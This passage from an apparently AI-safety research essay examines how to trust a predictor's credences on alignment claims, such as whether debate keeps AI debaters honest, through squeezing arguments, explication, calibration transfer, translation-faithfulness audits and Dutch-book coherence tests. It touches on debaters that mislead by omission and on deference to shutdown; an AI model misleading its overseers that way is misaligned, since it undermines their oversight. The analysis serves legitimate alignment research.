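A debater who neither lies nor withholds anything is surely honest, so *S* implies *I*. An honest debater does not lie, so *I* implies *N*. If the predictor gives *S* a credence of 0.6 and *N* a credence of 0.9, then *P*(*I*) is between 0.6 and 0.9.

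Provers might later settle both statements. There is a 0.6 probability that they would find *S* true, which would establish *I*, and a 0.1 probability that they would find *N* false, which would refute *I*. In the remaining case, which has probability 0.3, the debaters never lie but do leave things out. Mathematics cannot determine whether such debaters are honest, so even a perfect predictor's credences in *S* and *N* would then put no limits on *P*(*I*).

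A stricter definition can produce a weaker statement. In "every honest debater wins", honesty is the hypothesis. A strict definition of honesty covers fewer debaters, so it gives the necessary statement, *N*, and a loose definition gives the sufficient one, *S*. A prover can catch some mistakes about which is which, because both statements are formal and *S* implies *N* if the bracket is right. A disproof of that implication would show that at least one of the arguments connecting *S* and *N* to *I* is wrong.

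### When the bracket closes

In the 1960s the logician Georg Kreisel described a case in which the sufficient and necessary conditions turn out to be the same. Philosophers call this a squeezing argument. His example was logical validity in first-order logic, whose logical vocabulary consists of words such as "and", "not", "all" and "some". Informally, an argument is valid if its form guarantees that the conclusion is true whenever the premises are.

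Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, gives a version in three steps.

1. If an argument has a proof in a standard system of rules, it is valid, because every rule preserves truth.
2. If an argument is valid, it has no counterexample in the natural numbers. That is, nobody can reinterpret its names and predicates as being about numbers so that the premises are true and the conclusion is false.
3. If an argument has no counterexample in the natural numbers, it has a proof. This follows from the usual proof of Gödel's completeness theorem.

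For example, "some cats are black and some cats are old, so some cats are both" has a counterexample. If "cat" means number, "black" means even and "old" means odd, the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

The three steps form a circle, so the valid arguments are exactly the ones with proofs. Only the third step is a theorem, and the other two depend on what people mean by "valid".

In Kreisel's own version, the necessary condition is truth in every model that is a set. On a common reading, informal validity also covers structures too large to be sets, such as the universe of all sets, so it was not obvious that considering only models that are sets would be enough. Eastaugh (2026), in *From foundations to applications*, adds that anyone who accepts the argument must also accept some mathematics. Given certain weak axioms, the completeness theorem is equivalent to the principle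 that every infinite tree of sequences of 0s and 1s has an infinite path. That principle would be false if only computable sets existed. Accepting it adds little for Lean users, because Lean's standard axioms are far stronger.

A squeezing argument covers a whole class of claims at once. Anyone who accepts its first two steps can treat the probability that a first-order argument is valid as the probability that it has a proof. The only remaining mismatch probability is the chance that one of those steps is wrong, which has to be estimated only once.

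The main objection is that the argument can connect a formal notion of validity only to an informal one that someone has already sharpened. The philosopher Hartry Field presented it as showing that the intuitive notion coincides with the technical one. Smith replies that no intuitive notion is definite enough for this. People have no settled view on whether everything follows from a contradiction, or whether "the cup contains H₂O" follows from "the cup contains water". Someone first has to sharpen their ideas into a notion that answers such questions but is still informal, and they could have sharpened it differently.

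*On the methodology of informal rigour* (Dean and Kurokawa, 2021) describes Kreisel as more optimistic. He thought that once people find some ambiguities in a traditional notion, they expect an endless series of others, when a few distinctions are often enough. But his first step also takes the rules of classical logic for granted. Dean and Kurokawa note that people who prefer another logic could make a parallel argument with its rules if they had a completeness theorem for it. Another critic, Volker Halbach, expects an adequate analysis of validity to be obviously adequate, without an ingenious proof. Dean and Kurokawa answer for Kreisel that the coincidence needs a proof because it is not obvious. This seems right, and the fact that the coincidence isn't obvious would be a poor reason to reject an existing proof of it.

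Other concepts that can be squeezed are harder to find. Kreisel wanted to show that the continuum hypothesis, an undecided question about infinite sets, has a definite truth value. He proposed a definition of "definite" and judged it by test cases rather than squeezing it. Dean and Kurokawa suspect that the definition does not fit all of the cases. In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, Smith (2010) defends an informal proof that the computable functions are exactly those that fit the standard formal definition, but concedes that this is a minority view.

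The two definitions of honesty above differ, because a debater who selects true but misleading evidence meets only one of them. The statements *S* and *N* could still be equivalent for a particular game. If the opponent can always win by pointing out an omission, a debater who plays a best response may have to disclose everything relevant. A proof of this would make the choice between the two definitions irrelevant for that game.

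### Replacing the claim instead of matching it

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap would have questioned whether a formal concept has to match an informal one. He called replacing an inexact concept with an exact one "explication". De Benedetto (2023) emphasizes that exactness here is relative to a task, so the new concept has to be more adequate for some purpose. In one of Carnap's examples, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of fish, which had included whales, with a narrower one because it was more useful, not because they had discovered what everyone else meant.

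Kreisel thought Carnap gave up too early. Dean and Kurokawa quote his complaint that Carnap would not accept the problem of finding the correct formal concept and proving it correct.

If Carnap is right about a claim, its mismatch probability has no definite value, and the useful question is whether *F* is good enough for the decision. An operator could ask how much a robot would lose by deferring to people who err 12 percent of the time, instead of asking whether it "will let us switch it off." A credence in the answer needs no correction for mismatch, because *F* has replaced the informal claim.

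Using the old word for a formally defined concept can mislead readers. If researchers define honesty as never stating a falsehood and then prove that debaters are honest, many readers will conclude more than the proof supports. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, discuss a tension in Carnap's method between similarity to the old concept and fruitfulness. A formalization may teach people little if it stays close to the original concept, but a very useful one may describe a different concept.

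*Criteria for logical formalization* (2013) argues that adequacy is better judged by inferences than by truth conditions. For *F* and *I*, this would mean asking whether the same conclusions follow from both. This standard is stricter than the mismatch bound, which requires only that *F* and *I* have the same truth value. It would reject an *F* that is true by luck, and it is close to what fingerprinting checks.

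Kreisel's view fits words with a settled use. Mathematicians agreed about which arguments were valid long before anyone defined validity. Alignment researchers have no comparable record of agreement about "honest", "hidden agenda" or "mechanistic", so a formal definition of one of these words is probably an explication, whatever its author intended.

### Why calibration may not carry over

The calculations above also assume that the predictor's credence in this particular *F* is right. A good record does not guarantee that, because calibration is an average over a class of statements. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) points out that two predictors can have similar average calibration and still express very different confidence in individual cases.

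Suppose a predictor gives a credence of 0.9 to 1,000 statements, of which 980 come from ordinary mathematics and 20 are about alignment schemes. If 890 of the first group and 10 of the second are true, the predictor is perfectly calibrated overall, even though only half of the alignment statements are true. Those statements are too rare to affect the average much, and since provers seldom settle them, the predictor gets little feedback to correct the error.

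New definitions cause another difficulty. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, one mark of good reasoning is that, without more specific knowledge, a claim's probability matches the fraction of similar claims that are true. This works for a remote digit of π, which is a 7 about one time in ten. It is less clear which claims are similar to one about a new debate protocol. They could be conjectures in complexity theory, first attempts to formalize an idea, or claims that a proposed safety measure works, and these groups may have very different rates of truth.

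People also choose which alignment claims to ask about. They are more likely to ask about a claim that experts dispute than about a routine one, and the dispute may be evidence the predictor has not taken into account. Developers might even revise a scheme until the predictor's credence reaches 0.99. If one variant in a thousand is sound and receives that credence, and another one in a thousand is unsound but also receives it, half of the variants the search finds will be unsound. Unsound statements that receive such high credence might be so rare among ordinary questions that they never appear in the predictor's record.

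### The case for transfer

The best reason to expect calibration to carry over is that a formal statement about debate is still mathematics. Judging whether a theorem about prover-estimator debate is likely to be true requires probability, game theory and complexity theory, and other problems can test a predictor's skill in all three.

Researchers could also test transfer directly by collecting resolved statements from neighboring subjects, such as cryptography and auction theory, and scoring each subject separately. Preferably, the definitions in these statements would be newer than the predictor's training data. With 36 statements at a credence of 0.9, the standard error is 0.05, so a subject in which only 80 percent were true would be two standard errors off. If the predictor did well in 20 subjects, and alignment were like a subject drawn at random, alignment would have about a 5 percent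 chance of being the worst of the 21.

However, statements about alignment are not a random draw from the statements used to test the predictor, for the reasons above. The tests would also favor statements that provers can settle quickly. Researchers could reproduce part of the problem by letting people revise cryptography statements until the predictor gives them 0.99, then trying to prove or disprove the revised statements. A predictor that stayed calibrated on these statements would deserve considerably more trust on alignment schemes.

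Such tests would make the case for transfer to formal statements about alignment fairly strong. They would still provide little evidence about informal claims, because none of them checks whether the predictor understands what someone meant by "honest". Assessing informal claims requires an estimate of the mismatch probability.

### Forecasting the mismatch

We can ask a predictor that reads both *I* and *F* for this probability directly, and experts can supply the outcomes. A test might run as follows.

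1. Researchers collect informal claims along with their context, if possible from people who can still answer questions about what they meant.
2. Several systems translate each claim into Lean.
3. The predictor reads each pair and states the probability that the translation is unfaithful. Nobody may change these forecasts afterwards.
4. Experts audit a random sample without seeing the forecasts or knowing which system produced each translation.
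5. The researchers compute the Brier score and compare it with the score of a constant forecast equal to the overall error rate.

When people already know whether *I* is true, they can check for a mismatch directly once *F* is proved or disproved. For open claims, the experts can judge only whether *F* translates *I* faithfully. Since a mismatch requires an unfaithful translation, the probability that *F* is unfaithful is an upper limit on the probability of a mismatch and can serve as a cautious estimate of it.

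Suppose 100 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful. A constant forecast of 0.1 has a Brier score of 0.09. A better forecaster might give 0.4 to 200 translations, of which 80 are unfaithful, and 0.025 to the other 800, of which 20 are. Its score is 0.0675. More importantly, for those 800 translations, the person who asked could use a limit of 0.025 in the mismatch bound instead of 0.1.

The predictor has to be given *F* as well as *I*, because the same claim can have both faithful and unfaithful translations. When Zhang and colleagues varied the tools available to their translation agent, it translated 175 of the 227 textbook statements faithfully with at least one combination of tools, but only 27 with every combination.

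Researchers have already done much of the groundwork for such audits. Each item in Feng and colleagues' FaithAlign benchmark includes the relevant context and a list of implicit assumptions, and annotators can mark a link as faithful, unfaithful or undecidable. Patel and colleagues labeled 200 graduate-level statements and definitions as aligned or misaligned with their sources, because earlier measures of faithfulness had focused on easier mathematics and omitted definitions.

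*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) describes an audit in which annotators checked whether each formal statement matched its source sentence, whether any key claim was missing and whether every symbol could be traced to the source, its context or a library definition. The audit oversampled problems on which two automated judges disagreed, which makes an audit more informative but its raw error rate misleading. If judges disagree on 10 percent of translations, and 40 percent of those are unfaithful against 5 percent of the rest, the true error rate is 8.5 percent, but a sample with equal numbers from both groups would show 22.5 percent. According to the paper, its judge's agreement with people also may not hold for new data, because its prompt was still changing after that agreement was measured. Fixing the forecasts before the audit avoids this problem.

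Some systems already produce numbers that one could score. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) has a language model rate from 0 to 1 how well a formal assertion covers the intended meaning. It averages several ratings and discards candidates below a threshold. With enough expert labels, one could find out what share of candidates rated 0.875 are faithful, which need not be seven in eight.

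*Monotonic Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (2026) comes closer to the proposed test. It uses human evaluations to estimate the margin of error that a language model judge's scores need at different levels of certainty. The judges were most reliable on whether a translation preserved the logic of the source, and less so on whether its mathematics was consistent. The smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, needed narrower margins than GPT-4.1-mini but was worse at picking out the better translations. Similarly, a forecaster who always predicts the average can be calibrated but of little use.

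Checking against human review is essential in any case. *SemantEq* (2026) cites a study by Yousefzadeh and Cao that found large disagreement between a back-translation judge and manual review on miniF2F, a set of competition problems.

A good score on such a test might not transfer to alignment, because a predictor could be calibrated about mismatches in textbook mathematics and overconfident about mismatches in alignment. The test would need to include alignment claims, and experts who agree about what those claims mean. If the experts set aside claims whose meaning they can't settle, the score would cover only the claims that were clear to begin with. Training a predictor on the audits could also teach it to predict what the experts will accept, even when they are wrong.

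Everyone involved would miss some mistakes. In 2018, two years before Beth Barnes described obfuscated arguments, experts might well have accepted the first theorem about debate as a faithful version of "honest debaters win". If they had, a forecaster who gave that translation a 2 percent chance of being unfaithful would have received a penalty of 0.0004. The penalty would have stayed the same after Barnes's description unless someone had repeated the audit.

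## Scoring credences on natural-language statements instead

Because translating *I* into *F* is difficult, one might prefer to ask for a credence in the informal claim itself. LawZero's Predictor allows this because it accepts statements in ordinary language. Someone could ask it how likely debate is to keep a system honest without formalizing the claim in Lean. The Predictor would then have to interpret the claim, and Bengio and colleagues include several features that should help it do so correctly.

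### How the design handles meaning

The Predictor accepts only valid statements, which are either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is valid, even though nobody yet knows whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues read "Red is the best color" as expressing a preference, so it is not valid, but "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" is. Their accuracy argument covers only statements with a definite truth value. "Debate keeps the system honest" looks like a valid statement, but it may not be one if nobody has defined "honest".

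The training data separate facts from reports, so a paper on the benefits of debate is entered as a report. The Predictor learns about the claim in a report by explaining why someone made that claim. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might explain the report, which must include the statement that the claim is true. If someone writes on a website that the Earth is accelerating upward, the Predictor has to assign a probability to that being true, which should be tiny because the idea conflicts with most other data. This gives the Predictor practice in judging claims that nobody has verified.

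Bengio and colleagues expect a statement to acquire its meaning from everything it helps to explain, including paraphrases, translations, entailments, contradictions and measurements. They call this semantic anchoring. If the Predictor took "honest" to mean "sounds honest to a judge", it would need a special explanation for every text that calls a successful liar dishonest. Training favors simpler explanations, so the Predictor should learn the ordinary meaning.

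Anchoring may still leave a claim ambiguous. A Predictor has semantic coverage for a class of queries if it does not confidently exclude the intended reading, except where the data logically rule that reading out. Any remaining ambiguity should appear as uncertainty in its answer. In the earlier example, the speaker meant the off-switch claim to apply to a perfect human with probability 0.7 and to any human with probability 0.3. A Predictor that used only the first reading and answered 0.99 would lack coverage, while one that weighted both readings would answer about 0.7. But 0.7 could also be its credence in a clear but unproved conjecture, so the person asking would have to query each reading separately to find the source of the uncertainty.

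Epistemic caution means avoiding overconfidence relative to the exact Bayesian posterior. For a chosen level *ρ*, the Predictor fails on a query if its answer is less than *ρ*/2 from 0 or 1 while the posterior is more than *ρ* from that extreme. With *ρ* = 0.1, an answer above 0.95 is a failure if the posterior is below 0.90. The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every *ρ*, the share of people's queries on which it fails shrinks toward zero as training continues.

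### Proofs and assumptions

Only one of these properties has a proof, and the proof depends on an assumption.

| Part of the argument | Status | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The Predictor approaches the posterior on the queries people ask (Assumption 4.13) | Assumed | The posterior is the training target |
| Epistemic caution | Proved from Assumption 4.13 | A short deduction |
| Facts, not only reports, are central to the best explanations of the data (Assumption 4.10) | Assumed | One fact can explain many reports |
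| The Predictor has semantic coverage for the statements of interest (Assumption 4.11) | Assumed | Anchoring, and the language skills of existing models |

The proof of epistemic caution has two steps and relies almost entirely on Assumption 4.13. The first step shows that a failure requires a gap of more than *ρ*/2 between the Predictor's answer and the posterior. The second uses the assumption to show that gaps of that size become rare, so failures do too.

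A low failure rate, like good average calibration, still allows overconfidence about alignment schemes, because few queries are about them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Predictor may stay overconfident on rare queries, much as a well-established theory can break down under untested conditions. A failure is also a departure from the posterior rather than from the truth, so a cautious Predictor can be confident and wrong if the data are misleading.

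They describe the semantic assumptions as premises to test in any real system. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the program might be hardest, he mentioned the risk that the meaning of unobserved statements drifts during training. He had arguments that this should not happen but could not completely rule it out, and he suggested comparing the Predictor's interpretations with those of an ordinary language model. That comparison would miss any misreading they share.

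The tests that Bengio and colleagues propose mostly compare pairs of closely related queries. For the claim about debate, they might look like this:

- **Rewording and translation.** The claim should get the same credence in French as in English.
- **Entailment.** "Both debaters are honest" should not get a higher credence than "the winning debater is honest".
- **Contradiction.** The credences in the claim and in its negation should add up to 1.
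- **Facts and reports.** The credence in the claim should not simply follow the credence that some researcher made it.

They also want tests in subjects where the training data contain mostly reports, and alignment would be one of those subjects. All of these tests are practical because they don't require anyone to know whether debate keeps systems honest, but for the same reason they cannot measure calibration directly.

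### Where the evidence runs out

Some statements labeled as facts in the training data may be relevant to alignment. "The honest debater won 150 of 200 trials" would be a measurement, and a theorem about prover-estimator debate is a proven statement. The claim that debate keeps a system honest is neither, so nobody can compare the Predictor's credence in it with an outcome.

Bengio acknowledged in the talk that statements labeled as facts will not supply much training data, and proposed using explanations of reports to make up for this. This should work well for a claim about a chemical compound, because the claim being true would explain instrument readings from many laboratories, while chemists believing it would not. Most of the evidence about debate, however, consists of texts by a fairly small group of researchers who read one another's work. Those texts may be explained about equally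 well by a claim being true and by the field believing it, so the Predictor could learn to report what the field believes when someone asks whether the claim is true.

The translation problem also remains, as a problem of interpretation inside the Predictor, where no kernel checks anything. A Lean translator who assumes that the human never errs at least writes the assumption down, where a reader can find it. The Explainer's statements similarly show what the Predictor took into account, but they too are in ordinary language. An explanation that mentions "honest" debaters doesn't specify how the Predictor interprets "honest".

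Bengio and colleagues suggest, among other replies, recording a contested claim as a report that someone made it. The report is definitely true or false, whatever the status of the claim. This keeps the training data sound, but a person who asks about debate wants a credence in the claim itself, not in whether someone made it.

Their main reply is that the Predictor should be uncertain when anchoring is weak, and that the system around it can withhold the answer. A user can also treat any credence that is not close to 0 or 1 as "unknown". This suits a guardrail, because an operator who gets no clear answer can decline to act. It is less helpful for research, where the important questions might all come back as "unknown". Withholding answers also works only if the Predictor is uncertain when its interpretation is unreliable, so it doesn't catch statements that the Predictor misreads with confidence.

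They also argue that scattered misreadings are not dangerous, since Theorem 5.26 is about harms that need many coordinated errors. But a developer who relies on debate because of a single answer needs that answer to be right.

The natural-language design has one clear advantage for scoring. People can ask about informal claims whose outcomes can be observed, such as whether operators will err in more than 10 percent of the decisions in a planned trial. A record of forecasts about experiments on alignment schemes would be closer to the claims people care about than a record on pure mathematics.

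### Three credences that have to fit together

One can also use both routes, as in the paired set-up, by asking for credences in *I*, in *F* and in their having the same truth value. Probability theory limits which combinations of these three credences are possible.

Suppose the answers are 0.50 for *I*, 0.95 for *F* and 0.90 for agreement. By the mismatch bound, the first two can differ by at most 0.10, but they differ by 0.45.

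The three answers also determine the probability of each possible case. If *I* and *F* are both true, then all three statements are true. In every other case exactly one of them is. The sum of the three credences therefore equals 1 plus twice the probability that *I* and *F* are both true:

$$P(I \text{ and } F) = \frac{0.50 + 0.95 + 0.90 - 1}{2} = 0.675.$$

Subtraction gives the rest.

| Case | Implied probability |
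|---|---|
| *I* and *F* both true | 0.675 |
| *I* true, *F* false | −0.175 |
| *I* false, *F* true | 0.275 |
| *I* and *F* both false | 0.225 |

A probability cannot be negative, so the three answers are incoherent, meaning that no probability distribution fits them.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by treating credences as prices for bets that pay 1 if a statement is true. Here a bettor could buy a bet on *I* for 0.50 and sell bets on *F* and on agreement for 0.95 and 0.90. She takes in 1.35 more than she spends. In three of the four cases she then has to pay out 1 on balance, and in the remaining case she receives 1, so she gains at least 0.35 whatever the truth is. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. In general, the measure is

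$$\ell_\infty(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \ \min_j \ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i),$$

where *pᵢ* is the credence in statement *i*, *bᵢ* is the amount bet on it (negative for a sale), and *Mᵢⱼ* is 1 if the statement is true in case *j* and 0 otherwise. For the three answers above, the guaranteed profit is 0.35/3, or about 0.117 per unit bet.

This number is also how far the credences must move to become coherent, if the largest move is kept as small as possible. The repaired credences are about 0.617 for *I*, 0.833 for *F* and 0.783 for agreement. In each of the four cases, their total squared penalty is at least 0.04 lower than that of the original answers. One can therefore know that the original answers were worse without learning whether debate keeps systems honest.

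But this repair lowers the credence in *F*, the only one of the three backed by a scored record. Someone who trusts that record would keep the 0.95 and change one of the other answers. If the 0.90 for agreement is also right, the credence in *I* must be at least 0.85, and the informal claim is well supported. If the 0.50 for *I* is right, the probability of agreement is at most 0.55, and *F* is a poor guide to *I*. The test shows that at least one answer is wrong but not which one, so the person has to recheck the translation and ask more specific questions about *I*.

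The test is also much stricter for some answers than for others. If the credences in *I* and *F* are 0.50 and 0.95, only a probability of agreement between 0.45 and 0.55 is coherent. If both credences are 0.50, any probability of agreement will pass.

A predictor can misread a statement and still give coherent answers. One that always takes "honest" to mean "never says anything false" might answer 0.95, 0.95 and 0.97, which are coherent even if the person who asked also meant that the debaters leave nothing out.

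It is better to ask the three questions in separate queries, because a predictor that sees them together can adjust its credences to make them consistent. LawZero's Predictor keeps no memory between queries, which helps prevent this.

### Whether models' credences are coherent

Researchers have tested language models for coherence, though only on subjects far from alignment. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models to predict stock returns between August and December 2025. For each stock and day, they asked each model 14 questions in separate sessions, such as whether the next day's return would fall in a given range. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent. A bettor could exploit its inconsistencies for an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit bet, compared with 0.199 for the least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more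 coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

Two of their other results matter for the three-credence test. GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent when asked about two stocks jointly, and the credence that *I* and *F* agree is also a joint judgment. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold, and a query about an alignment scheme might come with several pages of definitions and background, some of which will be irrelevant.

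Even a model's credences in a statement and its negation may not sum to 1. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested 480 such pairs. The statements classified pairs of sentences or the conclusions of medical studies. For Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text, the sum differed from 1 by an average of 0.064. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, the average difference was 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities in words. It rose to 0.293 when the credences were taken from the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word, and by this method the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. So a model may not have a single credence to test, and the result depends on how the credence is extracted.

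Jev was least coherent when it was most uncertain. Its average miss was 0.142 on statements it gave a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 on those it gave at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. This is discouraging because a sensible predictor would often be unsure about open alignment claims. But Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) in which GPT-5's credences in a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 1. Stronger models may do much better, at least on this simple check.

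Coherence checks can also reveal a calibration error without any outcomes. For each item, Li and colleagues asked Jev about three labels, exactly one of which had to be right. Its three credences added up to 1.14 on average, so they were too high by about 0.047 each. One could do the same with informal claims about debaters who play best responses:

- Neither debater says anything false or leaves out anything relevant.
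- Neither says anything false, but at least one leaves out something relevant.
- At least one says something false.

Exactly one of these three claims is true of any given debate, so credences that add up to 1.14 would be too high on average, even if nobody ever finds out which claim is true. A predictor could still pass this check by assigning one third to each claim every time.

### Whether credences survive rewording

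In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) measured how rewording affected a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. They asked it about each of 1,500 facts in two wordings. One estimate of the model's confidence was the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed, which differed by 0.163 on average between the two wordings.

Much of that difference may be chance. If the model gives a particular answer half the time, two samples of 16 will differ by about 0.14 on average even when the wording is identical. The chance difference is smaller on questions the model answers more consistently, so rewording probably had some effect, but one can't tell how much without also comparing repeated samples of the same wording.

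When the model gave its confidence as a number, rewording changed the number by only 0.025. But a predictor that gives everything a credence of 0.99 will pass any test of rewording, and the model's stated confidence was close to certainty almost every time, including on a set of hard factual questions that it often got wrong.

Matta and colleagues also report that the model violated a rule of entailment on 31 percent of questions. They used questions with two steps, such as where the director of a film was born, and counted a violation if the model became less confident after learning the answer to the first step. A coherent person can do this too. She may be fairly sure the director was Anna, who was born in Paris, and then learn it was Ben, whose birthplace she doesn't know. The 31 percent figure therefore overstates the model's incoherence.

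Among nine further models, the smaller ones were more sensitive to wording, so the problem may shrink as models improve. Feng, Lou and Sharma found that rewording a statement did not change the meaning of the Lean translation in the translators they tested, whenever both translations compiled. But a model that translates two wordings in the same way may still give them different credences.

All these results come from ordinary language models. LawZero does not plan to start from one and would penalize inconsistency directly in training, although Bengio and colleagues do not expect the Predictor ever to be perfectly coherent. Anyone using the three-credence test therefore needs to know how incoherent a predictor is when the meaning is not in doubt. Researchers could measure this by having experts write exact English versions of formal statements and asking for the same three credences. A guaranteed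 profit of 0.117 per unit bet on a claim about debate is a good reason to suspect the interpretation if those answers typically allow a profit of 0.02, but not if they typically allow 0.10.
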